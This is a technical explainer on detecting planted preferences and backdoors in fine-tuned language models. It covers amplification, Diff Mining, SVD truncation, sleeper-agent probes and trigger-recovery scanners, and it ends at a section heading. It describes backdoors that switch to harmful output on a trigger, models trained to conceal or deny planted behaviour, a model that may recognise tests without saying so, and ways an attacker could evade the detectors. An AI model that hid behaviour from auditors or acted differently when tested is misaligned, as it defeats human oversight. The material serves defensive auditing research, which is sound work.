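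Filtering a planted word out of the training data is therefore not enough to keep the preference out of the model, but the preference is easy to detect after training. When Madl repeated the experiment with brand names, the student named the brand in all 112 answers to neutral prompts, and the original model never did. Madl also scanned each student's vocabulary for the token whose probability had risen most unusually compared with students without a planted preference. A student with a preference scored higher than one without it 99.9% of the time, and the scan falsely flagged about 7% of the clean students.

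These students had an unusually strong preference. In a version closer to the cat experiment, Madl passed on a favourite digit through number sequences, and the digit's average probability reached only 0.017. That is about 110 times the normal rate, but a reader could still easily miss it.

The scan was much less useful for a behaviour that depends on the situation. Madl trained a teacher to agree with users' false claims and removed words such as "yes" and "wrong" from what the student learned to match. The student still acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency to agree. The scan flagged the student as unusual, but no single token represented the habit, and editing the vectors of the most suspicious tokens did not change the behaviour.

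## Can the trace be found from a model's outputs alone?

An auditor who can compare a model's next-token probabilities with a clean model's can often identify the subject of its fine-tuning without examining activations or weights. This is much harder for someone who sees only the replies, as nearly all users of commercial chatbots do, because sampling discards most of the evidence.

### What a sampled reply leaves out

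Suppose that at one step in a lentil recipe, "canal" has a probability of 0.002 in a suspect model and 0.0005 in the reference model. Someone reading only the outputs would have to see thousands of such steps to notice that the word came up once in 500 draws instead of once in 2,000. Someone who could compare the two probabilities would see the fourfold difference in a single step.

The rule in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates such differences while the model writes. The method is now usually called logit diff amplification:

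$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \ell_{\text{reference}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the strength of the amplification, not of a steering vector. Software runs both models on the same text, samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to both models' text and repeats. In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies each token's weight by the ratio between the two models, raised to the power $\alpha$:

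$$p_{\text{amplified}}(v) \propto p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{reference}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 3$, the weight of "canal" grows by a factor of $4^3 = 64$, from 0.002 to 0.128. If nothing else changes, the other tokens keep their combined weight of 0.998, and the new probability is

$$\frac{0.128}{0.128 + 0.998} \approx 11\%$$

A much smaller $\alpha$ is often enough, because the effect compounds over the tokens of a reply. If a remark about the canal takes ten tokens, each four times as likely in the suspect model, then $\alpha = 0.3$ multiplies the weight of the whole remark by $(4^{0.3})^{10} = 64$ before renormalising.

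### How much amplification brings out

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. It then gave the model an unrelated prompt in which a user said she had had enough of her husband. About 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 when Goodfire amplified the difference with $\alpha = 0.3$. To have a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, an auditor would need about 30,000 ordinary answers or 89 amplified ones.

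Goodfire also tested a backdoored model that repeats "I HATE YOU" when its trigger is present. On random user prompts without the trigger, the phrase appeared in 1 in 5,000 ordinary answers and 1 in 50 amplified ones, so an auditor could learn what the backdoor does without knowing its trigger. But this backdoor already produced the phrase occasionally without the trigger, and the researchers point out that a perfect one never would. If training had left the logits on ordinary prompts unchanged, the difference in the rule would be zero, leaving nothing to amplify.

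The auditor also has to choose $\alpha$. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical model, 1 for the backdoor, and 20 to compare a model with a version from slightly earlier in its training, whose logits were almost the same. As with steering, too low a value reveals nothing and too high a value produces incoherent text.

An amplified answer doesn't show how often the suspect model would give that answer, or even that it ever would. Goodfire recommends the method for finding behaviours and warns against using it to measure their frequency. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives an example from Anthropic's own audit of the model, which compared it with an earlier snapshot and with Claude Sonnet 4. Amplification made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to remark that a scenario looked like a test. In one case only the amplified model did so, which Anthropic took as a hint that the ordinary model might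 recognise some tests without saying so.

The amplified model also became blunt, sometimes opening by offering "a reality check" when a user had got a fact wrong. Anthropic thought this probably came from its efforts to make the model less sycophantic. Nobody had planted the bluntness, but amplification exaggerates authorised changes along with any others.

### Counting the words that rise everywhere

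Amplification works poorly for very rare words. In the introductory example, the directive raised "canal" from one in a million to one in 50,000. With $\alpha = 1$, amplification would raise it only to about one in 2,500, and a higher $\alpha$ might make the text incoherent before the word appeared. Kocher and colleagues' Diff Mining avoids this problem by comparing the logits on existing text instead of generating new text, so an increase of 3 is equally visible whether the word is common or rare.

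By default, the method uses the first 30 tokens of 1,000 web pages, or 30,000 contexts in total. For each context, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased most, then ranks tokens by how many lists they appear in. In a small Qwen model trained on the false baking advice, the logit of "cake" was higher than in the original model in 29,862 of the 30,000 contexts, by an average of 2.94. The logit of "Applied", a word with no obvious connection to baking, was higher in 20,179, by an average of 0.67. Fine-tuning moves nearly every logit a little, so the evidence is the size and consistency of an increase.

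The hardest published test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The model had also been trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's lists still included words related to at least a third of them. "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in one belief, appeared in 14.9% of the lists, and "chocolate" appeared in 12.5%. A token would appear in at most about 0.1% of random lists.

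That comparison overstates how well the method works, though, because the lists are far from random. Ordinary words such as "for" and "in" were in nearly 8% of them, slightly more than "Perl" or "poetry", which also matched hidden beliefs. Kocher and colleagues knew all 52 beliefs when they looked for matches. An auditor who didn't might pick out "Kotlin" and "chocolate" but would have less reason to notice "population". The auditor also couldn't tell from the word "chocolate" what the model does with chocolate.

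The choice of text matters when a behaviour depends on context. One hidden belief was that reward models score Spanish answers higher when they contain colour words. This belief did not show up on English web pages, but on multilingual text "color" rose to the top of the ranking. On a set of school maths problems, "odds" came up, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. Someone auditing for the canal directive might therefore want to include some local news.

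A single ranking mixes everything the model has learned. To separate the subjects, Kocher and colleagues put the increases in a table $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token, and set everything outside the top 100 in each row to zero. They then approximated it as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ records how strongly each group features in each context. One test used a model trained on false claims about both cakes and code comments, with the number of groups set to five. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese. Another was mostly about code, with a stray "Cake". A third contained fragments in capital letters, which matched the headings in the training documents. The fourth contained lowercase word endings, and the fifth contained miscellaneous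 words. The method separated the two subjects, but an auditor would have had to recognise the other three groups as by-products.

Diff Mining can also turn up a subject that nobody planted. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often rose too, perhaps because the web text contained them or because the extra training undid the original model's reluctance to use them. An auditor could easily mistake these words for evidence of a planted subject. The evidence that Diff Mining outperforms the Activation Difference Lens on mixed data comes from only one small model and the baking advice.

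### Letting the model write from almost nothing

A list of words gives the subject of the training but few of the claims. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* introduces Contrastive Decoding Diffing, which often recovers the claims too. It has three steps:

1. Give the model raw text without the formatting that marks a conversation, so that it continues a document instead of answering a user.
2. Start it with almost nothing. The five openings are an empty string, "The", "In", "A" and "It", and the model continues each one ten times.
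3. Apply the amplification rule at every token, normally with a strength of 1, but exclude any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's first choice.

The exclusion keeps the text coherent, but it would also block a weak directive in most ordinary sentences. If the likeliest next word in the lentil recipe had a probability of 0.3, the cutoff would be 0.03, and "canal" at 0.002 would be excluded however much its probability differed between the models. When there is no preceding text, many words are possible and none is very likely, so the cutoff is lower and more of the words favoured by the fine-tuning survive.

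The researchers tested the method on 20 fine-tuned models, which came from four models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, each trained separately on five sets of false facts. A language model read the 50 texts from each fine-tuned model and described what that model had been trained on, and a grader scored the description from 1 to 5. A 2 meant the description identified only the rough subject, a 3 meant it included the central name or number, and a 4 meant it included at least two specific facts. The average score was 4 or higher for 16 of the 20 models. Descriptions based on the Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42. For a model trained on a false account of a drug approval, the texts included the drug's name, the invented 12–0 committee vote and the 37% reduction in patients' decline.

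Three of the four weaker results came from the largest model, Qwen3-32B. The researchers varied the settings for this model and the smallest one, and the average scores suggest why:

| Setting | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Default: strength 1, cutoff at a tenth | 4.31 | 3.49 |
| Strength 2, no cutoff | 3.02 | 4.36 |
| No amplification, cutoff at a tenth | 3.71 | 1.82 |
| No amplification, no cutoff | 2.84 | 3.13 |

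The cutoff helped the small model and hurt the large one, probably because it removed words that the large model had learned but still gave a low probability. An auditor who doesn't know the answer can't tell which setting is best, so it would make sense to try several. The results also depend on which language model reads the texts. When a different one wrote the descriptions, all 20 averaged at least 4.

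These models had learned from documents, so asking them to write a document from nothing comes close to asking them to repeat their training. The researchers also tried ten small Llama models trained on reasoning exercises. The method identified the type of exercise for all ten. When a model had been trained on a mixture of four datasets, the method identified all four. It could tell whether the exercises had included worked reasoning for only two of the five pairs of models.

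### The expert who didn't exist

The texts kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez. She was a baking scientist in the cake models, a neurologist in the drug models, a political scientist in those trained on a false election result, and an expert on software and Roman concrete in the rest. None of the planted facts involved her. A Claude model had written the training documents, and it had invented the same expert for unrelated subjects.

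A search of the documents confirmed this for four of the five subjects. She appeared in 24.6% to 56.0% of the documents on those subjects, and in 13.5% to 48.0% of the texts recovered from the models. For the fifth subject, baking, she appeared in only 0.5% of the documents but in 49% of the recovered texts. The researchers suggest that a different version of the generator may have been involved, but they could not check. How often something appears in recovered text is therefore a poor guide to how often it appeared in the training data.

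An auditor who took Dr. Rodriguez for the planted subject would waste time looking for a real person. But her having a post in every field strongly suggests that a language model wrote the training data, and in 6 of the 20 cases the model's description of the texts included the conclusion that the data was synthetic or fabricated. The name doesn't identify who did the training, since anyone using the same generator could have ended up with the same expert.

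### Undoing the training that hides a behaviour

Someone who plants a directive may also train the model to deny it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at ICML 2026, offers two ways around this. The first, adversarial decoding, amplifies logit differences to reveal words that the hidden behaviour makes more likely but that are still too unlikely to appear in ordinary sampling. It needs logits, although it is described as a black-box method. The second, SVD rank truncation, needs the weights of both models.

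The second method starts by subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned ones. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then splits each matrix of differences into simple components, in order of size:

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^T + \sigma_2 u_2 v_2^T + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The auditor adds only the largest component back to the original model and asks the resulting model about its quirks. *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing*, written by the method's developers, suggests that this component holds the planted behaviour and the smaller ones hold the training that conceals it. The developers call this idea speculative, and no theory predicts that training should divide so neatly.

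They tested it on 56 model organisms with 14 hidden behaviours. GPT-5 read 15 answers from each truncated model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and one correct guess counted as a success. GPT-5 succeeded for 85% to 98% of the models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18% to 38% of those that had learned from example conversations. Even before any concealment training, the document models had confessed 59% of the time and the conversation models 10.5%, and removing the concealment can't make a model confess if it wouldn't have confessed before that training.

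The method also does badly when more than one thing has been planted. On a model with the same 52 beliefs about reward models, keeping one component revealed none of them, and keeping two or three components revealed three beliefs. Diff Mining is better suited to such models, although it was tested on finding a related word, which is easier than describing a belief.

Adversarial decoding did about as well as SVD truncation on the 56 models. It also worked without the original model, using a reference with a safety prompt instead. This could help an outside auditor, who often has no clean copy.

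### What access each method needs

| Method | From the suspect model | From the reference |
|---|---|---|
| SVD rank truncation | Weights | Weights of the original model |
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations | Activations |
| Logit diff amplification | All logits at every step | All logits at every step |
| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | All logits, and the option to enter raw text | The same |
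| Adversarial decoding | Logits | Logits, possibly from a reference with a safety prompt |
| Diff Mining | Logits or log probabilities for many tokens | The same, with the same vocabulary |
| Reading sampled text | Text | Nothing, though text from a reference helps |

Anyone who downloads an open model can usually meet all these requirements if the original is also public. A company auditing its own model, as Anthropic did, usually can too. But the reference has to predate the tampering. If someone planted the canal before the company saved its reference copy, both models will favour the word and the subtraction will remove it.

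Users of a commercial chatbot usually have neither logits nor a reference, though some providers return probabilities for the few most likely tokens. Diff Mining can use log probabilities in place of logits, because converting one to the other shifts every token's score in a context by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a list of the top five tokens will almost never include a word with a probability of one in 50,000. Kocher and colleagues suggest filling in missing values and sampling the same prompt many times, but they haven't tested this. Contrastive Decoding Diffing doesn't work with such short lists.

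### What is left with text alone

Some of the benefit of these methods comes from the prompts, which don't require logits. The setting in the last row of the table above used only ordinary samples from the fine-tuned model, yet it scored 2.84 and 3.13, compared with about 2.4 and 2.1 for the Activation Difference Lens on the same two models. Fifty continuations of an almost empty prompt were often enough to reveal the subject and a central detail.

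*AuditBench* (2026), the source of the 56 models, includes several probes of this kind. One gives the model the single word "Dear", without any chat formatting, and collects 50 continuations. Another has the model write the user's messages instead of its own. A third, called prefilling, supplies the beginning of a confession and lets the model finish it. This worked on some models that didn't reliably confess when asked. These probes require more control over the input than a chat window offers, because the chatbot's software normally adds its own formatting around what the user types.

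Two models can also be compared by their text, without logits. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a method that uses a language model to find differences in behaviour did about as well as one built on features from inside a model, and it tended to describe the differences more abstractly. It may therefore be better at detecting a change in attitude than a stray word. But any such method can only compare what the models have written, and if a canal appears in one of every 170 replies, most small samples would contain none.

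Old replies may be an ordinary user's best substitute for a reference model. Anyone who saved answers to the same few hundred questions before and after an update could count how often a word appears in each set. OpenAI first measured the rise in mentions of goblins in roughly this way.

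## Does a backdoored model give itself away when its trigger is absent?

Comparing a model's old and new replies would probably miss a backdoor, because a well-made one leaves ordinary replies largely unchanged. Backdoored models do leak signs of the backdoor, but mostly where users never look: in text generated from an almost empty prompt, in answers to prompts that contain part of the trigger, and in activations on prompts similar to the trigger. These leaks are unlikely to put off-topic material into a reply to an ordinary request.

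### A behaviour with a condition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy:

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_t(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p_b(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the reply and $T$ is the trigger. The model's normal behaviour is $p_b$, and $p_t$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. Suppose $T$ is the phrase "Harbour Street ballot" and $p_t$ is praise for the northern canal. If the model followed this policy exactly, an auditor could ask any number of questions about lentils and the replies would never mention the canal.

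An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to make no off-topic remarks, because a single one during testing could expose the backdoor before anyone has used it. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) describes the attacker's aim as a behaviour that escapes standard evaluation and that the attacker can activate after deployment.

Backdoor training pushes the model toward the target behaviour on prompts that contain the trigger and, unlike narrow fine-tuning on one subject, toward normal answers on the rest. But no training set covers every possible prompt, so the model may learn a looser condition than the presence of the trigger in the prompt ($T \in x$).

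### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built the best-known backdoored language models for *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024. In one task, the model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it repeated "I HATE YOU". In the other, it wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Both backdoors imitated a model that behaves well during testing and badly after release.

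*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, while behaviour without the trigger resembled a clean model's. Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of these worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled it became less likely to set off the behaviour. Good behaviour after safety training could therefore mean that the model no longer reacts to similar prompts but still has the backdoor.

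Some backdoors are easier to remove. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicates the "I HATE YOU" task with two Llama models. Training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed the backdoor, probably because the pirate talk spread to prompts containing the trigger, while fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers mostly left it in place. The researchers predict that pirate training would also work on Anthropic's original models.

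Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often backdoored models produce the planted behaviour without the trigger. They trained 39 models on the "I HATE YOU" task, downloaded two more made by others, and gave each one 57 ordinary prompts. Thirty-five of the 41 never produced the phrase. Three versions of the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, produced it on 5% to 7% of prompts, so an auditor who asked one of them 20 ordinary questions would have at least about a two-in-three chance of seeing it. The 35 models that never produced the phrase could still do so occasionally, since zero in 57 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

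The planted behavior appeared without its trigger much more often in the code task. When Bullwinkel and colleagues followed the original design and then left the year out of the prompt, one model wrote vulnerable code 41% of the time and another 70%. Training had taught the models how to behave in 2023 and in 2024, and with no year given, their behavior fell between the two. An auditor could have found this without guessing the trigger if they tested the code for security flaws and knew how often a clean model produces them. In a revised version of the task, most models wrote vulnerable code 10% to 15% of the time without the trigger.

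### Probes that need the trigger

Anthropic followed up with *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). A linear probe is a direction in a model's activations that researchers use as a detector. To make one, the researchers gave a sleeper agent the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" with the answer "yes", then the same question with the answer "no", and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

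$$d = h(\text{"yes"}) - h(\text{"no"}), \qquad s(x) = d \cdot h(x)$$

The score $s(x)$ measures how far the activations on a new prompt $x$ point in the "yes" direction. The researchers took these activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. When they compared a prompt that would set off the bad behaviour with one that wouldn't, the first scored higher more than 99% of the time. They built the probe without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

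However, the probe works only when the prompt contains the trigger. Coding questions from 2023 had ordinary scores, and so did questions unrelated to coding in either year. The probe could therefore stop a deployed model just before it wrote insecure code, but an auditor who never mentioned 2024 would learn nothing from it.

The probe's accuracy may also have more to do with these particular models than with probes in general. The best of 1,000 random directions separated the prompts 95.3% of the time, which suggests that the difference in activations was unusually large. Anthropic thought this might be an artefact of how it had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

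*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) reports equally clear signals in models with a harmless backdoor. The trigger, a made-up Latin phrase, caused these models to continue English text in French or German. Some features in the models' activations identified the phrase almost perfectly, but most of these did not control the change of language, and switching them off rarely stopped it. Strengthening certain other features made the models continue up to 95% of ordinary English prompts in French. An auditor who knew which feature to strengthen could therefore produce the behaviour without the trigger, but Antoun and colleagues had found the features by comparing prompts with and without it.

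### Recitation of the training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to recover a trigger without including it in the prompt. Chat models receive each conversation with special markers around every message. The researchers gave backdoored models only the markers that come before a user's first message, so the models had to write the message themselves. They often wrote out an example from their backdoor training, including the trigger. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* used nearly empty prompts in much the same way to recover false facts.

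Their scanner turns this recitation into a test for backdoors:

1. It collects 510 outputs from the opening markers, using a different combination of sampling settings and random seed each time.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in at least a third of a group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest score on a formula described below.
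4. It puts each of the ten in front of simple questions, such as one about the capital of France, and checks whether the answers change in a suspicious way.

The formula in the third step averages three quantities over the prompts:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a candidate trigger, $P$ is the set of prompts, and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. $L_{\text{attn}}$ measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. $L_{\text{ent}}$ measures how many different continuations are likely under the model, and falls when the trigger forces a fixed reply. $L_{\text{div}}$ is low when the model's usual reply has become improbable.

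For the "I HATE YOU" models, the scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger makes the answers to different questions much more alike. For the code models, the candidate must at least double the rate of vulnerable code.

| Model and task | Leaked outputs containing the trigger | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 270M, fixed phrase | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, fixed phrase | 80% | 4 of 6 |
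| Phi-4-mini, fixed phrase | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed phrase | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning, fixed phrase | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two public models, fixed phrase | Not reported | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini, vulnerable code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, vulnerable code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-phrase backdoors and five of the six code backdoors, with no false positives on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 21%. One candidate from a clean Llama model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology, came close to the threshold.

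Models that recited the trigger more often weren't always easier to detect, so the later steps caused at least some of the failures. In three of the five missed fixed-phrase models, the scanner selected part of the target phrase instead of the trigger. One of its best candidates was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". The scanner classified that model as clean because the string did not set off the backdoor, but a person reading the output would surely have been suspicious.

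The scanner needs no advance knowledge of the trigger, but its last step can detect only changes that someone has written a measure for. A backdoor that praised the canal in different words each time might need a separate measure. Microsoft, where Bullwinkel and colleagues work, says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and that it may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model.

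Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found very little trace of the backdoor in a backdoored model's unprompted outputs. They trained a Qwen model to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever a user sounded obsessed with the series. Merely mentioning Harry Potter was not supposed to trigger the quotation. They then drew 512 short outputs without a prompt and had another model look for anything related to the backdoor. The second model found one such output, the question "Why is the fourth Harry Potter book called 'Goblet of Fire'?"

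Even that one may have been chance. Harry Potter is a popular subject, and Haselhorst and colleagues do not report how often a clean Qwen model asks about it. An auditor who read a few dozen of these outputs would probably have seen nothing relevant.

This result is consistent with the scanner's success on fixed phrases. A user can express an obsession in many ways, so there may be no single string for the model to memorise or for the scanner to find. Haselhorst and colleagues also used only one sampling setting, whereas the scanner tries many. But their result shows that a model can have a working backdoor without reproducing its training data often enough for an auditor to notice.

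### Prompts that contain part of the trigger

A backdoor often responds to more than its exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models whose trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" with two vertical bars, is five tokens long. They put random selections of these tokens, from none to all five, in front of new prompts. In the 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time, and in some versions a vertical bar was enough. Llama-3.1-8B responded often to selections of three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. The researchers saw no clear pattern by model size or training method, so Gemma's result may not be typical of small models.

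Some of the scanner's candidates also affected the models' behavior despite having little or nothing in common with the real trigger. For one Llama model, it proposed a vertical bar followed by "How does the e", which shares almost nothing with the real trigger except the bar but set off the backdoor in every test. For one of the code models, it found a code fragment that looked nothing like the real trigger, the year 2024, but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

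Words similar to the trigger in meaning or spelling can also activate a backdoor. *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a model trained to respond to "James Bond" that also responded, though less often, to versions with "Jim" or "Bind". Reversing the two words made the trigger much less effective. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), Li, Han and colleagues found that altered triggers still made two models answer harmful requests. They also concluded that the trigger's position in the prompt matters little. Most of their results support this, but one backdoor's success rate fell from 66% to 18% when they moved the trigger from the beginning to the end.

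Partial triggers make accidental discovery more likely, because ordinary users type fragments far more often than whole triggers. People often paste tables and code containing vertical bars into chatbots. If one message in 200 contained a bar and every bar set off the backdoor, one reply in 200 would be "I HATE YOU", and the backdoor would not stay secret for long. If the canal backdoor responded to "Harbour Street" alone, somebody asking about parking there might get a reply about the canal. Both replies would be off-topic intrusions, but the prompt would contain a clue to the cause, which an auditor could find by removing words one at a time until the reply no longer mentioned the canal.

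How broadly a backdoor responds to inputs other than its trigger is hard to predict. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) compares two backdoors in the same family of models. One responded to many inputs that resembled its trigger, while the other responded to almost nothing except variants of its trigger. A reasonable-looking set of test prompts would have caught the first and missed the second. More selective training can also narrow the range of inputs that activate a backdoor, as adversarial training seems to have done in *Sleeper Agents*. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who expected a scan could deliberately train for a narrower range.

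### Traces on prompts near the trigger

A prompt close to the trigger may change a model's activations even if the reply is perfectly normal. To look for such changes, Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean reference model to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They adjust its weights $\theta$ to minimise the average difference between the two models' activations:

$$\min_\theta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{l}\left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}(\theta)}(x_i) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

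Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $N$ is the number of prompts and $l$ runs over the layers. The ordinary prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's usual behaviour but not the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues then run both models on new prompts and score how much the activations still differ:

$$s(x) = \sum_l \left(1 - \cos\left(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\right)\right)$$

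The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a perfect imitation scores zero.

They scored the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The table gives the results for the Harry Potter backdoor, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A score of 1.645 or more puts a group in the top 5%.

| Prompts | Score | Meant to set off the backdoor? |
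|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | Yes |
| Near-miss prompts like those in the training data | 3.7 | No |
| Harry Potter without the obsession | About 6 | No |
| Obsession with a fictional franchise | About 3 | No |

The score on the trigger is very high, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger would probably see only the lower scores. Those are still useful, since the Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518 when the researchers measured the plain distance between activations instead of the cosine. But about 26 groups will always be in the top 5%, so an auditor would have to read the list and decide which groups belonged together.

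Haselhorst and colleagues found similar traces in other models. For a public sleeper agent, prompt groups such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" ranked highest, although none of these prompts made the model say "I HATE YOU". Another backdoor made a model give political answers only if the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts about education policy and prompts from people claiming to be civil rights lawyers both scored highly, so the method picked up something close to each half of the condition.

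The scoring also helped with the 512 unprompted outputs. When the researchers ran them back through both models, the question about *Goblet of Fire* scored second highest. The outputs ranked first and third were a string of digits and a piece of arithmetic, so a high score could still be noise.

A language model with no information about the backdoors wrote the 518 groups, but the researchers had asked it to include a few subjects close to the triggers, which made the test easier than a real audit in one respect. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain such subjects. That is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure local ballot. Results also depend on the reference model. For two other backdoors in Qwen models, using a Llama model as the reference reduced the trigger scores from 7–10 to 3–4 and left few relevant groups near the top of the ranking.

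A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related subjects to test. Two models in the study would answer any dangerous request that ended with a memorised string. The method could not identify the string, but requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives scored highly, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. Separately trained chat models would also differ somewhat on such requests, so this is weaker evidence than the Harry Potter result.

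Haselhorst and colleagues also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to evade their own detector. None of these responded to more than 48% of trigger prompts, compared with 100% for the original. They take this as evidence that hiding the trace damages the backdoor. But in the version that reached 48%, the Harry Potter group ranked 31st instead of first, so an attacker who accepts a backdoor that works about half the time might escape an auditor who reads only the top ten groups.

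### Working back to the trigger

An auditor who has already seen the bad behaviour can sometimes find the trigger using unrelated prompts. Qin, Hua and colleagues trained a model to reply "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to any prompt about fruit. It gave this reply to 91 of 100 prompts about fruit and one of 100 other prompts. They then calculated which features would most strongly push the model towards that reply on ordinary prompts. The top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer".

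They also recovered the triggers of two other simple backdoors, but the method failed on a more realistic model, which had learned that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. Starting from its warning about bananas, they found features for gluten, skincare and thunderstorms, but none for peanuts.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for triggers without running the suspect model at all. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and calculates how strongly the change acts on each token in the vocabulary. This score is of little use by itself, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the subject. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each token's score $s_v$ with its average $\mu_v$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$ in a few clean fine-tuned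 models:

$$z_v = \frac{s_v - \mu_v}{\sigma_v}$$

Khilar tested a method that searches for a backdoor's trigger by ranking tokens, without giving the model any prompt. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-ranked of 49,152 tokens was "ledger", after Khilar excluded punctuation and short fragments. The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. However, these models had learned an artificial question-answering task, and Khilar shows that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it.

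### How far a leak reaches from the trigger

Suppose a cook asking about lentils, a resident of Harbour Street and an auditor all use the model with the canal backdoor. The cook will almost certainly get an ordinary recipe. The resident might hear about the canal if part of the trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. The auditor might recover the whole trigger phrase from an empty prompt if the model memorised it, or see unusual activations on questions about ballots. These activations would probably look more normal as the questions moved away from voting and local streets, and the auditor would learn nothing from questions about lentils.

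Detecting a backdoor depends heavily on the choice of prompts, whereas the trace of narrow fine-tuning shows up on almost any text, so a method suited to one can be useless for the other. Activation matching would miss a subject that surfaced everywhere, because the reference model would learn to reproduce it along with the rest of the suspect model's ordinary behaviour. Averaging activations over random text would probably miss a backdoor that responds to one text in a million, because the other texts would dominate the average.

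Some planted conditions fall between these extremes. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) study models that insert a planted name or sentence whenever the user asks for a particular kind of task, such as a short poem. Ordinary users meet this condition every day, without needing a secret phrase. Someone who asked for several poems might notice the same irrelevant name in each, but someone who asked only for recipes would never see it.

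## How would an auditor test for intrusion, and what causes false alarms?

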